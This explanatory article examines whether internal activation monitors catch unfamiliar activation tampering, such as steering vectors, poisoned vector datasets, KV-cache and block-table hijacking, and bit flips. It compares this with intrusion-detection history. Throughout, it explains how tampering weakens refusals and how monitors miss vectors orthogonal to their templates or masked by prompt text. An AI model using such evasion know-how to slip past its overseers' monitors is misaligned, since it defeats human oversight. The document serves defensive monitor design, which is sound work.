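# Can internal monitors catch activation tampering they were never trained on?

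## What activation tampering is and what a monitor can see

Activation tampering is an unauthorised change to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. An internal monitor is a detector that reads the activations and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Anyone who builds or buys a monitor needs to know whether it will catch attack methods it was not trained on.

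Internal monitors can sometimes catch activation tampering they were never trained on. Monitors trained on examples of tampering have caught new content injected by a familiar method, but they can miss nearly all tampering when the method changes. Detectors that need no attack examples avoid this weakness, but they tend to raise more false alarms or require more computation.

### Activations, layers and steering

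Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole thing as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes that vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier token positions, and the other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately. If $x_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, then

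$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\tilde{x}_l).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream remains there until a later layer removes it, so a monitor that reads layer 30 can pick up tampering introduced at layer 20. A monitor at layer 10 can pick it up only through the text the model goes on to write.

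Steering exploits the same additive structure. Someone picks a layer and replaces the activation $h$ there with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. The commonest way to get $v$ is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the average activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{-}).$$

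For example, the first set might be twenty requests that end with an instruction to write in lowercase, and the second set might be the same requests without that instruction. Adding the resulting vector makes the model write in lowercase when nobody has asked it to.

A monitor reads only the sum $h'$, and $h$ itself varies a lot from prompt to prompt. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) derives that if ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the strength of the signal is $\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$. A push is therefore easier to detect along directions in which normal activations vary less. The formula describes the best possible detector, which already has $v$. For an unseen attack, the detector doesn't have $v$, and that is most of the difficulty.

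### How little it takes to do harm

Even a random vector can make a model comply with some harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) pushed the activations of several open-weight models in random directions while sending them harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. They also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into components that people can label. Of 1,000 such directions, 668 got the model to comply with at least five of 100 harmful requests, and the most effective one was labelled "brand identity". The pushes were large, between 0.75 and 2 times the length of an average activation at that layer.

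Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that the labelled directions are more dangerous than random ones, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but that gap comes from a single test request. On the full set of 100, random vectors reached 17% on Llama 3 8B and labelled directions reached 11% on Llama 3.1 8B, at a different layer, so the ranking looks unsettled. A vector's meaning is a poor guide to its danger, and a monitor that relied on a blocklist of sinister concepts would miss a vector labelled "brand identity".

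Part of the explanation seems to be geometric. Models tend to represent refusal along a particular direction, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links the damage to how much a steering vector overlaps with it. On one 14-billion-parameter model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Removing the overlapping component consistently reduced this kind of harm, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the refusal component does not fully restore safety. A monitor that watched only the refusal direction would therefore cover a good part of the problem but miss an unknown remainder.

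### Who could tamper

Tampering requires some way to write to the model's computation, which a person typing into a chat window normally lacks. The most direct way is through the serving process, the program that runs the model and answers requests. Its operator has this access, and so does anyone who breaks in. Attackers may not need custom code. Ko and Chen (2026) built vLLM Hook, an open-source plug-in for the widely used serving engine vLLM that lets a configuration file control the reading and changing of internal states. The plug-in has legitimate uses, but anyone who can edit such a file can presumably steer the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for conventional signs of a break-in, such as another program attaching itself to the inference process's memory. An intruder with full control of that process could also feed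 the monitor clean activations.

Some services sell steering as a feature, so their customers can alter a model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues used one such public interface, with its default settings, to get past a model's refusals.

An attack can also arrive through a third-party component. Users share steering vectors and the prompt sets used to compute them. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a set by swapping 4–6% of its tokens for near-synonyms. The resulting vector still produced the advertised behaviour, such as writing in Spanish, but also pushed the model away from refusal. Harmful requests succeeded 20–55% of the time, 19–51 percentage points more often than with the clean vector. Recomputing the vector from the published texts doesn't reveal the attack, because the texts themselves are poisoned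 and the result matches exactly. This case is a borderline fit for the definition of tampering, since the operator authorised the vector but not its effect on refusal.

The remaining way to alter activations is through hardware, by flipping bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studies accidental flips, caused by high-energy particles or ageing silicon, and finds that models are most vulnerable while they process the prompt and produce the first token of the answer. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another customer on the same machine.

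### What else moves activations

Three other attacks can look similar from inside the model. Altering the weights changes the network's stored parameters. These changes persist across requests, and the model computes its activations correctly from the wrong parameters. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, which an attacker has trained into the model's weights. When the trigger appears, the computation runs exactly as the weights specify. Hostile prompts change only the input. They can change activations a lot, but they don't interfere with the computation.

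*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that tampering by steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Roughly, the activations of all possible prompts form a countable set of points in a continuous space, so a shifted point has probability zero of landing on another one. Even a vector built to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to match at the next. On three models, the paper's searches for an equivalent prompt also ended far from the steered activations.

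This is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a detector. The theorem rules out only exact matches, without setting a minimum distance, and a monitor can't compare an activation with every possible prompt.

Activation tampering and a change to the input can look much alike to a simple monitor. *SteeringFrames* (2026) trained innocuous-looking additions to the input of a model that handles images and text. A monitor that measured activations along the direction each addition had been trained on raised an alarm for 91–100% of test prompts, with its false-alarm rate set at 5%, although nobody had tampered with the model's computation. Such an alarm shows that activations have moved in a certain direction, but someone still has to find out why.

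A change in activations may also have a legitimate cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests in which researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of graders and evaluations. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering as a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Subtracting a certain direction made models less likely to follow the hidden instructions. Adding it instead on Llama 3.1 8B raised the rate of following them from 13.5% to 55.8%, so an attacker could use the same vector.

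Operators don't always disclose their interventions. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that the first version of the Fable 5 card said Anthropic would silently degrade answers about frontier model development, using methods that could include steering vectors. After criticism, the company switched to a visible fallback to another model. Because steering can be authorised and activations don't show who approved it, a monitor needs a list of authorised interventions to distinguish them from attacks.

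### How to score a monitor

A monitor typically gives each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Suppose that someone tests a monitor on 100 tampered cases and 1,000 clean ones (the counts are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of tampered cases that raise an alarm, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that raise one, here 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both, perhaps to 70% and 1%, so neither figure means much without the other. Real tampering is probably far rarer than the one case in eleven in this table, so a much smaller share of real alarms would be true than the 90 out of 140 here.

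AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random tampered case scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It applies to any two groups. In *SteeringFrames*, for example, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.99, and one of the trained additions cut that to 0.55. A high AUROC on familiar data does not show that a measurement will withstand an input designed to defeat it.

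Sample size matters too, especially for rates near zero. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report no false alarms for their detectors and list 125 clean trials in their set-up. Zero out of 125 is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4%, which would mean about 24,000 false alarms per million clean requests.

### Four grades of novelty

Claims that a monitor catches "unseen" attacks can mean very different things. It helps to sort them by how far the test departs from the training data:

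1. A new concept, injected by a known method.
2. A new way of computing the vector.
3. A new place, strength or timing.
4. A new kind of tampering altogether.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven language models to report when someone had injected a vector into them, so each model served as its own monitor. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others, which makes this a grade 1 test. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections and the worst detected 43.3%.

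They then kept one model, Gemma 2 9B, and changed how they computed the vector, which is grade 2. Detection was high for methods whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, at 96% for a difference between cluster centres and 91% for the weights of a logistic regression. It was 1% for vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. Detection closely followed the angle to the training direction (a correlation above 0.9), and they conclude that the model had learned to recognise a region of directions rather than anomalies in general.

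The same model did not flag 94% of random vectors, and the experiment scored this as correct because the training data had included random noise as something to ignore. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, however, random vectors weakened refusals. The two experiments used different layers, positions and strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a buyer should still ask which interventions a monitor's training data labelled as harmless.

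Grade 3 covers changes that an attacker can make without a new vector, such as which tokens to steer, how strongly, and at which layer. The experiments already described steer different tokens. Fonseca Rivera and Africa inject at a single token, Aidakhmetov and colleagues steer only while the model processes the prompt, and Korznikov and colleagues steer nearly every token of both prompt and answer. On Gemma, detection rose from 0% at a strength of $\alpha = 0.5$ to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The training data included all three strengths, so the misses reflect weak signals more than a failure to generalise. *Steering Awareness* reports good detection from the middle of the network onwards, but each of those detectors was trained and tested at the same depth, so it is unclear whether one trained at layer 28 would detect an injection at layer 20.

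Grade 4 attacks add no steering vector. Several tamper with the key-value cache, where a serving engine stores what attention has computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of this cache with entries computed from a different topic, and the model changed the subject although the visible prompt stayed the same. This worked only when they replaced the entries at every layer.

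In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated a much smaller change, a single flipped bit in a part of the cache that many requests share. On trivia questions, the flip changed about 0.5% of the answers that had been correct, and 59% of the changed answers were wrong. Because the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data instead of watching outputs.

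*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts the table recording which block of cache belongs to which request, so that one customer's request draws on another's context. The cached values themselves are unchanged. In a medical test with 248 scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question, depending on the model and the judge. The same model computed every activation in the borrowed block, but from another customer's prompt, so a detector of unnatural vectors might well flag none of them.

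## Choosing between known signatures, departures from normal, and rules

Nobody can list every way of tampering in advance, so a monitor's designer first has to decide what to compare activations with: examples of known attacks, a model of normal operation, or a rule about what the system may do. People who defend computer networks have faced the same choice for more than forty years and have tested the options on attacks new to their detectors.

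### Three approaches to detection

Automated intrusion detection goes back to James Anderson's *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report for the US Air Force. Anderson proposed that computers search their own audit trails (logs of who did what) for signs of misuse. For example, someone using a stolen account might log in at odd hours or use the machine far more than the account's owner. Anderson also recognized that an intruder who seized control of the machine could work below the level at which it kept logs, a limit that also applies to activation monitors.

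Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning's hypothesis was that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so a detector could find intrusions by keeping statistical profiles of normal use. In one simple version, the detector tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of some quantity, such as failed logins per hour, and raises an alarm when a new observation $x$ satisfies

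$$|x - \mu| > d\,\sigma.$$

At most $1/d^2$ of normal observations can fall outside that range, whatever their distribution. With $d = 4$, the false-alarm rate is at most 6.25%, as long as normal behaviour still matches the profile.

This is an anomaly detector. It needs a large sample of normal behaviour, ideally free of attacks, and no information about attacks. It can in principle catch any attack that shifts the quantities it measures, but new but harmless behaviour also sets it off. Stefan Axelsson later showed that these false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. The detector also misses attacks that stay within the normal range, and an attacker may design one to do so.

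A signature detector uses descriptions or labelled examples of known attacks and raises an alarm when it finds a match. A good signature produces few false alarms and identifies the attack, which helps whoever has to respond. Signature detectors are weak against attacks that nobody has described yet, and even published vulnerabilities can go without a signature for a while. Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011) found that new rules for Snort, a widely used open-source network detector, generally appeared within 100 days of a vulnerability's disclosure.

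Specification-based detection checks a system's behaviour against rules for what it is supposed to do. Ko and colleagues (1997), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems*, wrote down the permitted behaviour of 15 Unix programs that run with full administrator privileges, then searched the audit trail for violations. A rule might allow a mail server to write to mailboxes but not to the password file. A new attack that breaks such a rule is as easy to catch as a familiar one. However, somebody has to write a correct specification for each program, and the method misses attacks that stay within the rules.

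### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large comparison of detectors on old and new attacks, sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes a private network that imitated the traffic between a small air force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. The laboratory chose a simulation because real traffic would have exposed private information and live attacks could have damaged working systems.

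Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks, which they used to tune their systems. They then ran the systems on two weeks of unlabelled traffic that mixed familiar attacks with new ones. Four of the six systems relied on hand-written signatures or on rules that a program had learned from the labelled attacks. The test traffic contained 120 attacks in four categories:

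| Category | Attacks in test | Best detection rate, all attacks | Detection of new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (scanning for weak points) | 17 | Almost 97%, at about 8 false alarms a day | Similar to old attacks |
| User-to-root (an ordinary user gains administrator powers) | 38 | Roughly 60–70%, at under 4 false alarms a day | Similar to old attacks |
| Denial of service (overloading or crashing a machine) | 43 | 65%, with very few false alarms | Below 25% |
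| Remote access (an outsider gets into a machine) | 22 | Below 35% | Below 25% |

At 10 false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category caught between 63% and 93% of the old attacks on average. Lippmann and colleagues write in their abstract that the best systems missed roughly half of the new remote-access and denial-of-service attacks, but their results give a detection rate below 25%. The "half" seems to refer to attack types that were missed entirely. The three best all-round systems entirely missed nine of the 15 new types, including all four that the laboratory had invented for the test.

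Some of the missed attacks were obvious. Almost every system missed one that sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds. New probes and user-to-root attacks were about as easy to catch as old ones because they left similar traces. The new probes used the same protocols as the old ones, and many of the new user-to-root attacks also ended by opening an administrator's command line. But even a trivial change to a known attack could prevent detection. Most systems missed a variant of a known file-download attack that used smaller files.

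One group entered an anomaly detector that used neural networks to learn the normal sequences of operations in particular Unix programs. It caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on a machine running the Solaris operating system, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two systems with hand-written rules caught 77% and 91% of the same attacks, each with less than one false alarm a day. The anomaly detector therefore caught two more attacks than the better rule-based system but raised more than ten times as many false alarms. Its detection rate is promising, but 22 attacks is a small sample.

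A specification might have caught another attack that the three best all-round systems missed. A single crafted email made the mail server add an entry to the password file, and the attacker could then log in as administrator. A rule forbidding the mail server to edit that file would have flagged the attack without any knowledge of the underlying bug, as long as the detector could observe changes to the file.

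The laboratory ran a second round in 1999, designed mainly to measure performance on new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on 18 systems from eight groups, tested on 58 types of attack. Ten of the types were never detected by any system. Even with the best system chosen for each type, 21 types would have gone undetected at least half the time. For the best system in each category, the average detection rate was 72% on old, undisguised attacks and 19% on new ones, at no more than 10 false alarms a day.

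In the 1999 paper, Lippmann and colleagues also examine why systems missed attacks. Sometimes the detector never received the evidence. Many systems missed an attack on ARP, the protocol that matches network addresses to physical machines, because they did not monitor it. In other cases the detector received the evidence, but its threshold was set for fast scans and slow ones stayed below it. Lippmann and colleagues point out that one can predict some of these failures by listing the traces an attack leaves and checking whether the detector reads them. The same check is worth doing for an activation monitor before any experiment, starting with whether the monitor reads any layer after the point of injection.

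### Problems with the simulated traffic

These figures are reliable only if the simulated traffic was realistic. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), found no published evidence that the laboratory had checked whether its traffic would trigger false alarms at a realistic rate. Real networks carry many harmless oddities, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, which the simulation seems to have left out. The simulation also carried little traffic. McHugh calculated rates of about 9 to 51 kilobits per second on four of the training days, compared with an average of about 500 for one university building with around 100 workstations. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expects, 10 a day on the simulated base would become a hundred or more in that building.

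Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much such artefacts could matter by building a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It read one byte from each packet that opened a connection, noted which of the 256 possible values occurred in training, and raised an alarm at any other value. The best version, which read the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the whole test. That would have put it among the leading systems of 1999.

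The trick worked because only 29 different remote addresses opened connections in the two weeks of simulated attack-free traffic, so an attacker's address stood out just for being new. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 such addresses on a real university server. When they mixed the university's traffic into both the training and the test data, the same detector caught none of the 177 attacks. They also found that attack packets often had a lower value in one counter field than normal packets, probably because the laboratory had generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

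A test of an activation monitor could easily repeat this mistake. If clean prompts run through ordinary serving code and tampered ones through a modified version that rounds numbers differently, a classifier might score very well just by learning the rounding difference. Mahoney and Chan's experiment suggests a simple safeguard: try a detector too crude to work, and distrust the test if that detector succeeds.

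These criticisms cast more doubt on the low false-alarm rates and the successes of anomaly detectors than on the finding that signatures missed new attacks. An unrealistically easy test can inflate a detection rate, but it doesn't explain why so many systems overlooked 10,000 identical emails. Lippmann and colleagues likewise say they could explain the 1999 misses from the attack traces and the workings of each system, whatever the background traffic. Still, the episode left the field without an agreed standard. Mell, Hu and colleagues, who included members of the Lincoln Laboratory team, conclude in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that there was no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous method for testing detectors.

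### Whether signatures can catch newer attacks

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the common belief that signature detectors can't catch new attacks at all and found it too strong. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) still write in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* that such systems "fail entirely against novel variants".

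Signatures can catch some attacks that appeared after they were written, but far too few to rely on. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set, of which 173 were already known when the rules came out and 183 were newer. Snort detected 54% of the known attacks on average, and 17% of the newer ones. The rules that caught newer attacks matched ingredients that many attacks share, such as requests for sensitive files or long runs of do-nothing instructions. Some of these rules were also prone to false alarms or easy to evade, and after looking into this Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for newer attacks at 8.2%.

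The study is also a good template for testing a monitor by freezing the detector and then trying it on attacks that came later. It measures whether the detector can catch attacks that are new to its rule set, which matters even if other people already knew about them.

The 54% also means that Snort missed nearly half of the attacks its rules could in theory have covered. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2019) traced several misses of this kind to their causes. In one, the attacker had inserted commands into a database query. Snort's rule for this technique matched the text "1=1", which is common in such attacks but was absent from this one. Snort raised alerts on only 4 of 62 malicious instances, and those alerts were for unusually small packets.

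Snort's design guidelines recommend that rules target the weakness, because there may be endless ways to exploit it. Ficke and colleagues found that Snort had several rules for a famous Windows flaw, but none fired when an attacker exploited it. Suricata, a similar detector with a different default rule set, caught the attack and identified the flaw. Having a signature for an attack family therefore does not guarantee detection of every attack in that family.

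### What machine learning is good at finding

Learned anomaly detectors are meant to catch new attacks that hand-written signatures miss. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few operators used these detectors when researchers had published so many. Their central argument is that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble its training examples than things unlike anything it has seen.

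A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That would be reasonable if the examples covered all normal traffic, which is the "closed world" of the title. But traffic on real networks varies so much that new, harmless behaviour keeps appearing. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and the anomaly score gives the analyst little help in telling an attack from harmless but unusual traffic.

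Sommer and Paxson accept machine learning but recommend giving it a narrow task and working out why it succeeds. They expect it to do better on variations of known attacks. The DARPA results fit this view fairly well, since the new attacks that systems caught were mostly ones that resembled old attacks. A more recent product fits it too. According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML*, the learned detector that now comes with Snort can catch "zero-day variants", which are by definition similar to something known, without new signatures.

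Recent results suggest that even familiar attacks are hard to identify when examples are scarce. Apurba and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on a dataset of 3.5 million network connections, 97% of them harmless and the rest spread over nine categories of attack. They scored each classifier by macro F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and gives every category equal weight. The best classifier, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.475 out of 1, while a neural network labelled everything harmless. On a smaller test set with balanced categories, the tree-based classifier scored 0.678.

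These scores don't test Sommer and Paxson's claim directly, because every category of attack appeared in the training data. They also count a misnamed attack as an error, even if the detector would still have raised an alarm. But they help put the difficulty of unseen attacks in perspective, because even the rarest category, worms, had 246 examples in the whole dataset, while a detector has no examples of an unseen attack to learn from.

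The 1998 anomaly detector did catch every user-to-root attack on its machine without learning from attacks, probably because it modelled individual Unix programs, a much narrower target than network traffic. Each program performs similar operations in a similar order every time it runs, so a hijacked one stands out. Anomaly detectors have a better chance when normal behaviour is this repetitive. Whether activations are this repetitive depends on how the monitor measures them.

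### From network traffic to activations

All three approaches carry over to activations. A probe trained on examples of steering is a signature detector, although nobody wrote its signature by hand. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned model missed vectors that pointed away from its training direction, a failure much like that of the rule that matched "1=1". As with the probes of 1998, good results on a new attack may only mean that it leaves the same trace as an old one, so a buyer should ask how similar the test vectors were to the training vectors.

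An anomaly detector has to cope with activations that shift with the topic, language and format of normal prompts, so a rare but innocent request may look as strange as an attack. Researchers do have one advantage over those in network security, because they can produce as many labelled pairs as they want by running the same prompt with and without tampering, without having to simulate a network. But the tampered examples will only cover methods that the researchers have thought of.

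The analogy to networks fails for specifications, which can in principle be far stricter for activations. The weights and the input determine each activation, apart from small rounding differences, so a monitor can require it to equal the value the model's own equations produce. A network specification can only set limits, such as which files a mail server may edit, because the next packet depends on what people and distant machines do, which nobody can calculate. If someone adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream, the observed value differs from the expected one by $\alpha v$ at that point, and a monitor that recomputes the expected value needs no prior knowledge of $v$.

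An anomaly detector checks only whether an activation looks typical, whereas this rule checks whether it is correct for the request at hand. The cache values that BlockJack takes from another customer may look typical, but they break the rule because they don't follow from the prompt. The rule misses backdoors in the weights and hostile prompts, since neither violates it, and it flags steering that the operator has authorised.

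## Training a detector on known tampering

If the designer of a signature detector knows exactly which vector an attacker will use, they can use statistics to derive the best possible detector. The same calculation shows how quickly that detector fails when the attacker uses a different vector.

### The best detector for a known vector

Suppose that clean activations at some layer follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that records how much activations vary in each direction. Steering moves the mean to $\mu + \alpha v$ and leaves the spread alone. An observed activation $h'$ then has one probability density under tampering and another under normal operation, and the logarithm of their ratio works out as

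$$\log\frac{p(h' \mid \text{tampered})}{p(h' \mid \text{clean})} = \alpha\, v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best detector at any given false-alarm rate raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold. Only the first term depends on $h'$, so the monitor just has to compute

$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu)$$

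and compare it with a threshold. Engineers call this a matched filter. It is very cheap, because the designer can compute $\Sigma^{-1}v$ in advance, which leaves one dot product per token.

On clean inputs, $s$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$. Tampering raises the mean by $\alpha\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$. In standard deviations, the shift is

$$d = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

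which is the signal-to-noise ratio that Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive. If the threshold lies $z$ standard deviations above the clean mean, the detection rate is $\Phi(d - z)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below $x$. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires $z \approx 3.09$, so a shift of 6 standard deviations gives a detection rate of $\Phi(2.91)$, or about 99.8%.

The direction of the push matters as much as its length. If normal activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a push of length 6 shifts them by 6 standard deviations in the first direction but only 0.6 in the second. Even the best detector would catch the push in the second direction only 0.6% of the time.

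Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and their mean depends on the prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's version of the formula subtracts $\mu(x)$, the mean for the prompt $x$. A monitor without this value has to subtract an average over all prompts, so ordinary differences between prompts add to the noise.

### When the attacker uses a different vector

Now suppose that the designer built the filter for a vector $u$, but the attacker injects $v$. The shift in standard deviations is no longer $d$ but $\rho d$, where

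$$\rho = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}}.$$

This is the whitened cosine, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors after rescaling the space so that normal activations vary equally in every direction. For an attack with $d = 6$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate falls as follows:

| Whitened cosine | Shift the filter registers | Detection rate |
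|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 standard deviations | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

The attack is equally strong in every row, and a filter with the right template would catch it 99.8% of the time. At a cosine of 0, the filter raises an alarm no more often than it does on clean inputs. A vector that points opposite to the template lowers $s$, so a filter that raises an alarm only at high values misses it. Raising an alarm at both extremes fixes this, and with the right template and the same overall false-alarm rate, the filter still catches 99.7% of attacks.

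Researchers usually report ordinary cosines, which can be misleading here. In the two-direction example, suppose the template points along the high-variance direction, $(0, 1)$, and the attack vector tilts slightly away from it, $(0.3, 0.95)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0.95, but their whitened cosine is only 0.30.

A designer can also run many filters at once and raise an alarm if any exceeds its threshold. With 500 templates, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1% means allowing each filter about 0.0002%, which raises $z$ to about 4.6. The matching filter still detects 92% of exact matches, down from 99.8%. For an attack whose closest template has a whitened cosine of 0.7, that template's filter drops from 87% detection to 34%. Adding templates also cannot cover the whole space. In several thousand dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero,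 so an arbitrary new vector is likely to be nearly perpendicular to every template.

### Teaching a model to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used fine-tuning to find a suitable computation instead of building such filters by hand. To make a vector for a concept, they took the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 152 household objects. They then injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the last token of a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

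The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training used 6,828 detection examples and an equal number of ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's other abilities. Half of the detection examples had an injected concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest were split equally between clean prompts and injections of random noise.

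Before training, none of the seven models detected more than 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, five detected at least 85%, and Qwen 2.5 32B detected the most. DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B detected half or fewer. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen 2.5 7B reached 85.5%. Naming the injected concept was harder, with success rates between 29% and 78%.

Of the 121 test concepts, 65 are the words for dog, water, sun, bread and friend in 13 languages, so the set covers fewer than 121 distinct meanings. Each concept's vector also comes from the same kind of sentence, with the same household average subtracted. The vectors may therefore share a component, and a detector that had learned this component could easily recognise a new concept's vector.

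Fonseca Rivera and Africa regard the jump in Gemma 2 9B's detection rate between strengths of 0.5 and 2 as consistent with their formula, but the formula predicts a gentler S-shaped rise. Fitting $\Phi(d - z)$ to the rates at strengths of 1 and 2 (56% and 94%), with $d$ proportional to strength, gives a detection rate of 29% at 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The actual detection rate at 0.5 was zero, and the main test produced no false alarms. The formula is a rough guide to this detector at best, which is unsurprising because the layers after the injection are not linear and the model has to settle on one answer.

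Some conditions made the detector less reliable. When the researchers varied the position of the injection on Gemma, the false-alarm rate was 4–6%, which fits poorly with the zero in the main test. A detector trained on injections a quarter of the way through Gemma reported an injection on every clean prompt. The surrounding text could also hide an injection. In one example, the prompt was about loving cats, the injected vector was for "dog", and the model reported no anomalies. With this kind of distraction, detection was 70% at a strength of 2 and rose to 84% at 16. An attacker who can also influence the prompt might exploit this weakness. A filter on activations alone would share it only if the text happened to change $s$.

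### Which new vectors the trained model detects

For the transfer test, Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for concepts in eight other ways and scaled them to the length of the training vectors. They also tried random directions. The cosines in this table are ordinary ones, measured against the vector that the training method gives:

| How the vector was computed | Detection rate | Cosine |
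|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (the training method) | 89% | 1.00 |
| Difference of geometric medians | 96% | 0.94 |
| Difference of cluster centres (k-means) | 96% | 0.91 |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 91% | 0.86 |
| Weights of a support vector machine | 89% | 0.80 |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 64% | 0.70 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 1% | 0.29 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 3% | 0.29 |
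| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 9% | 0.24 |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.00 |

The regressions and the support vector machine are classifiers that separate a concept from the baseline, and their weights point from one to the other much as a difference of averages does. PCA and ICA look for directions along which a concept's activations vary. The methods fall into two clusters, with no cosine between 0.29 and 0.70, so the results can't show where in that gap detection drops sharply. A monitor's designer should test some vectors with cosines in that gap.

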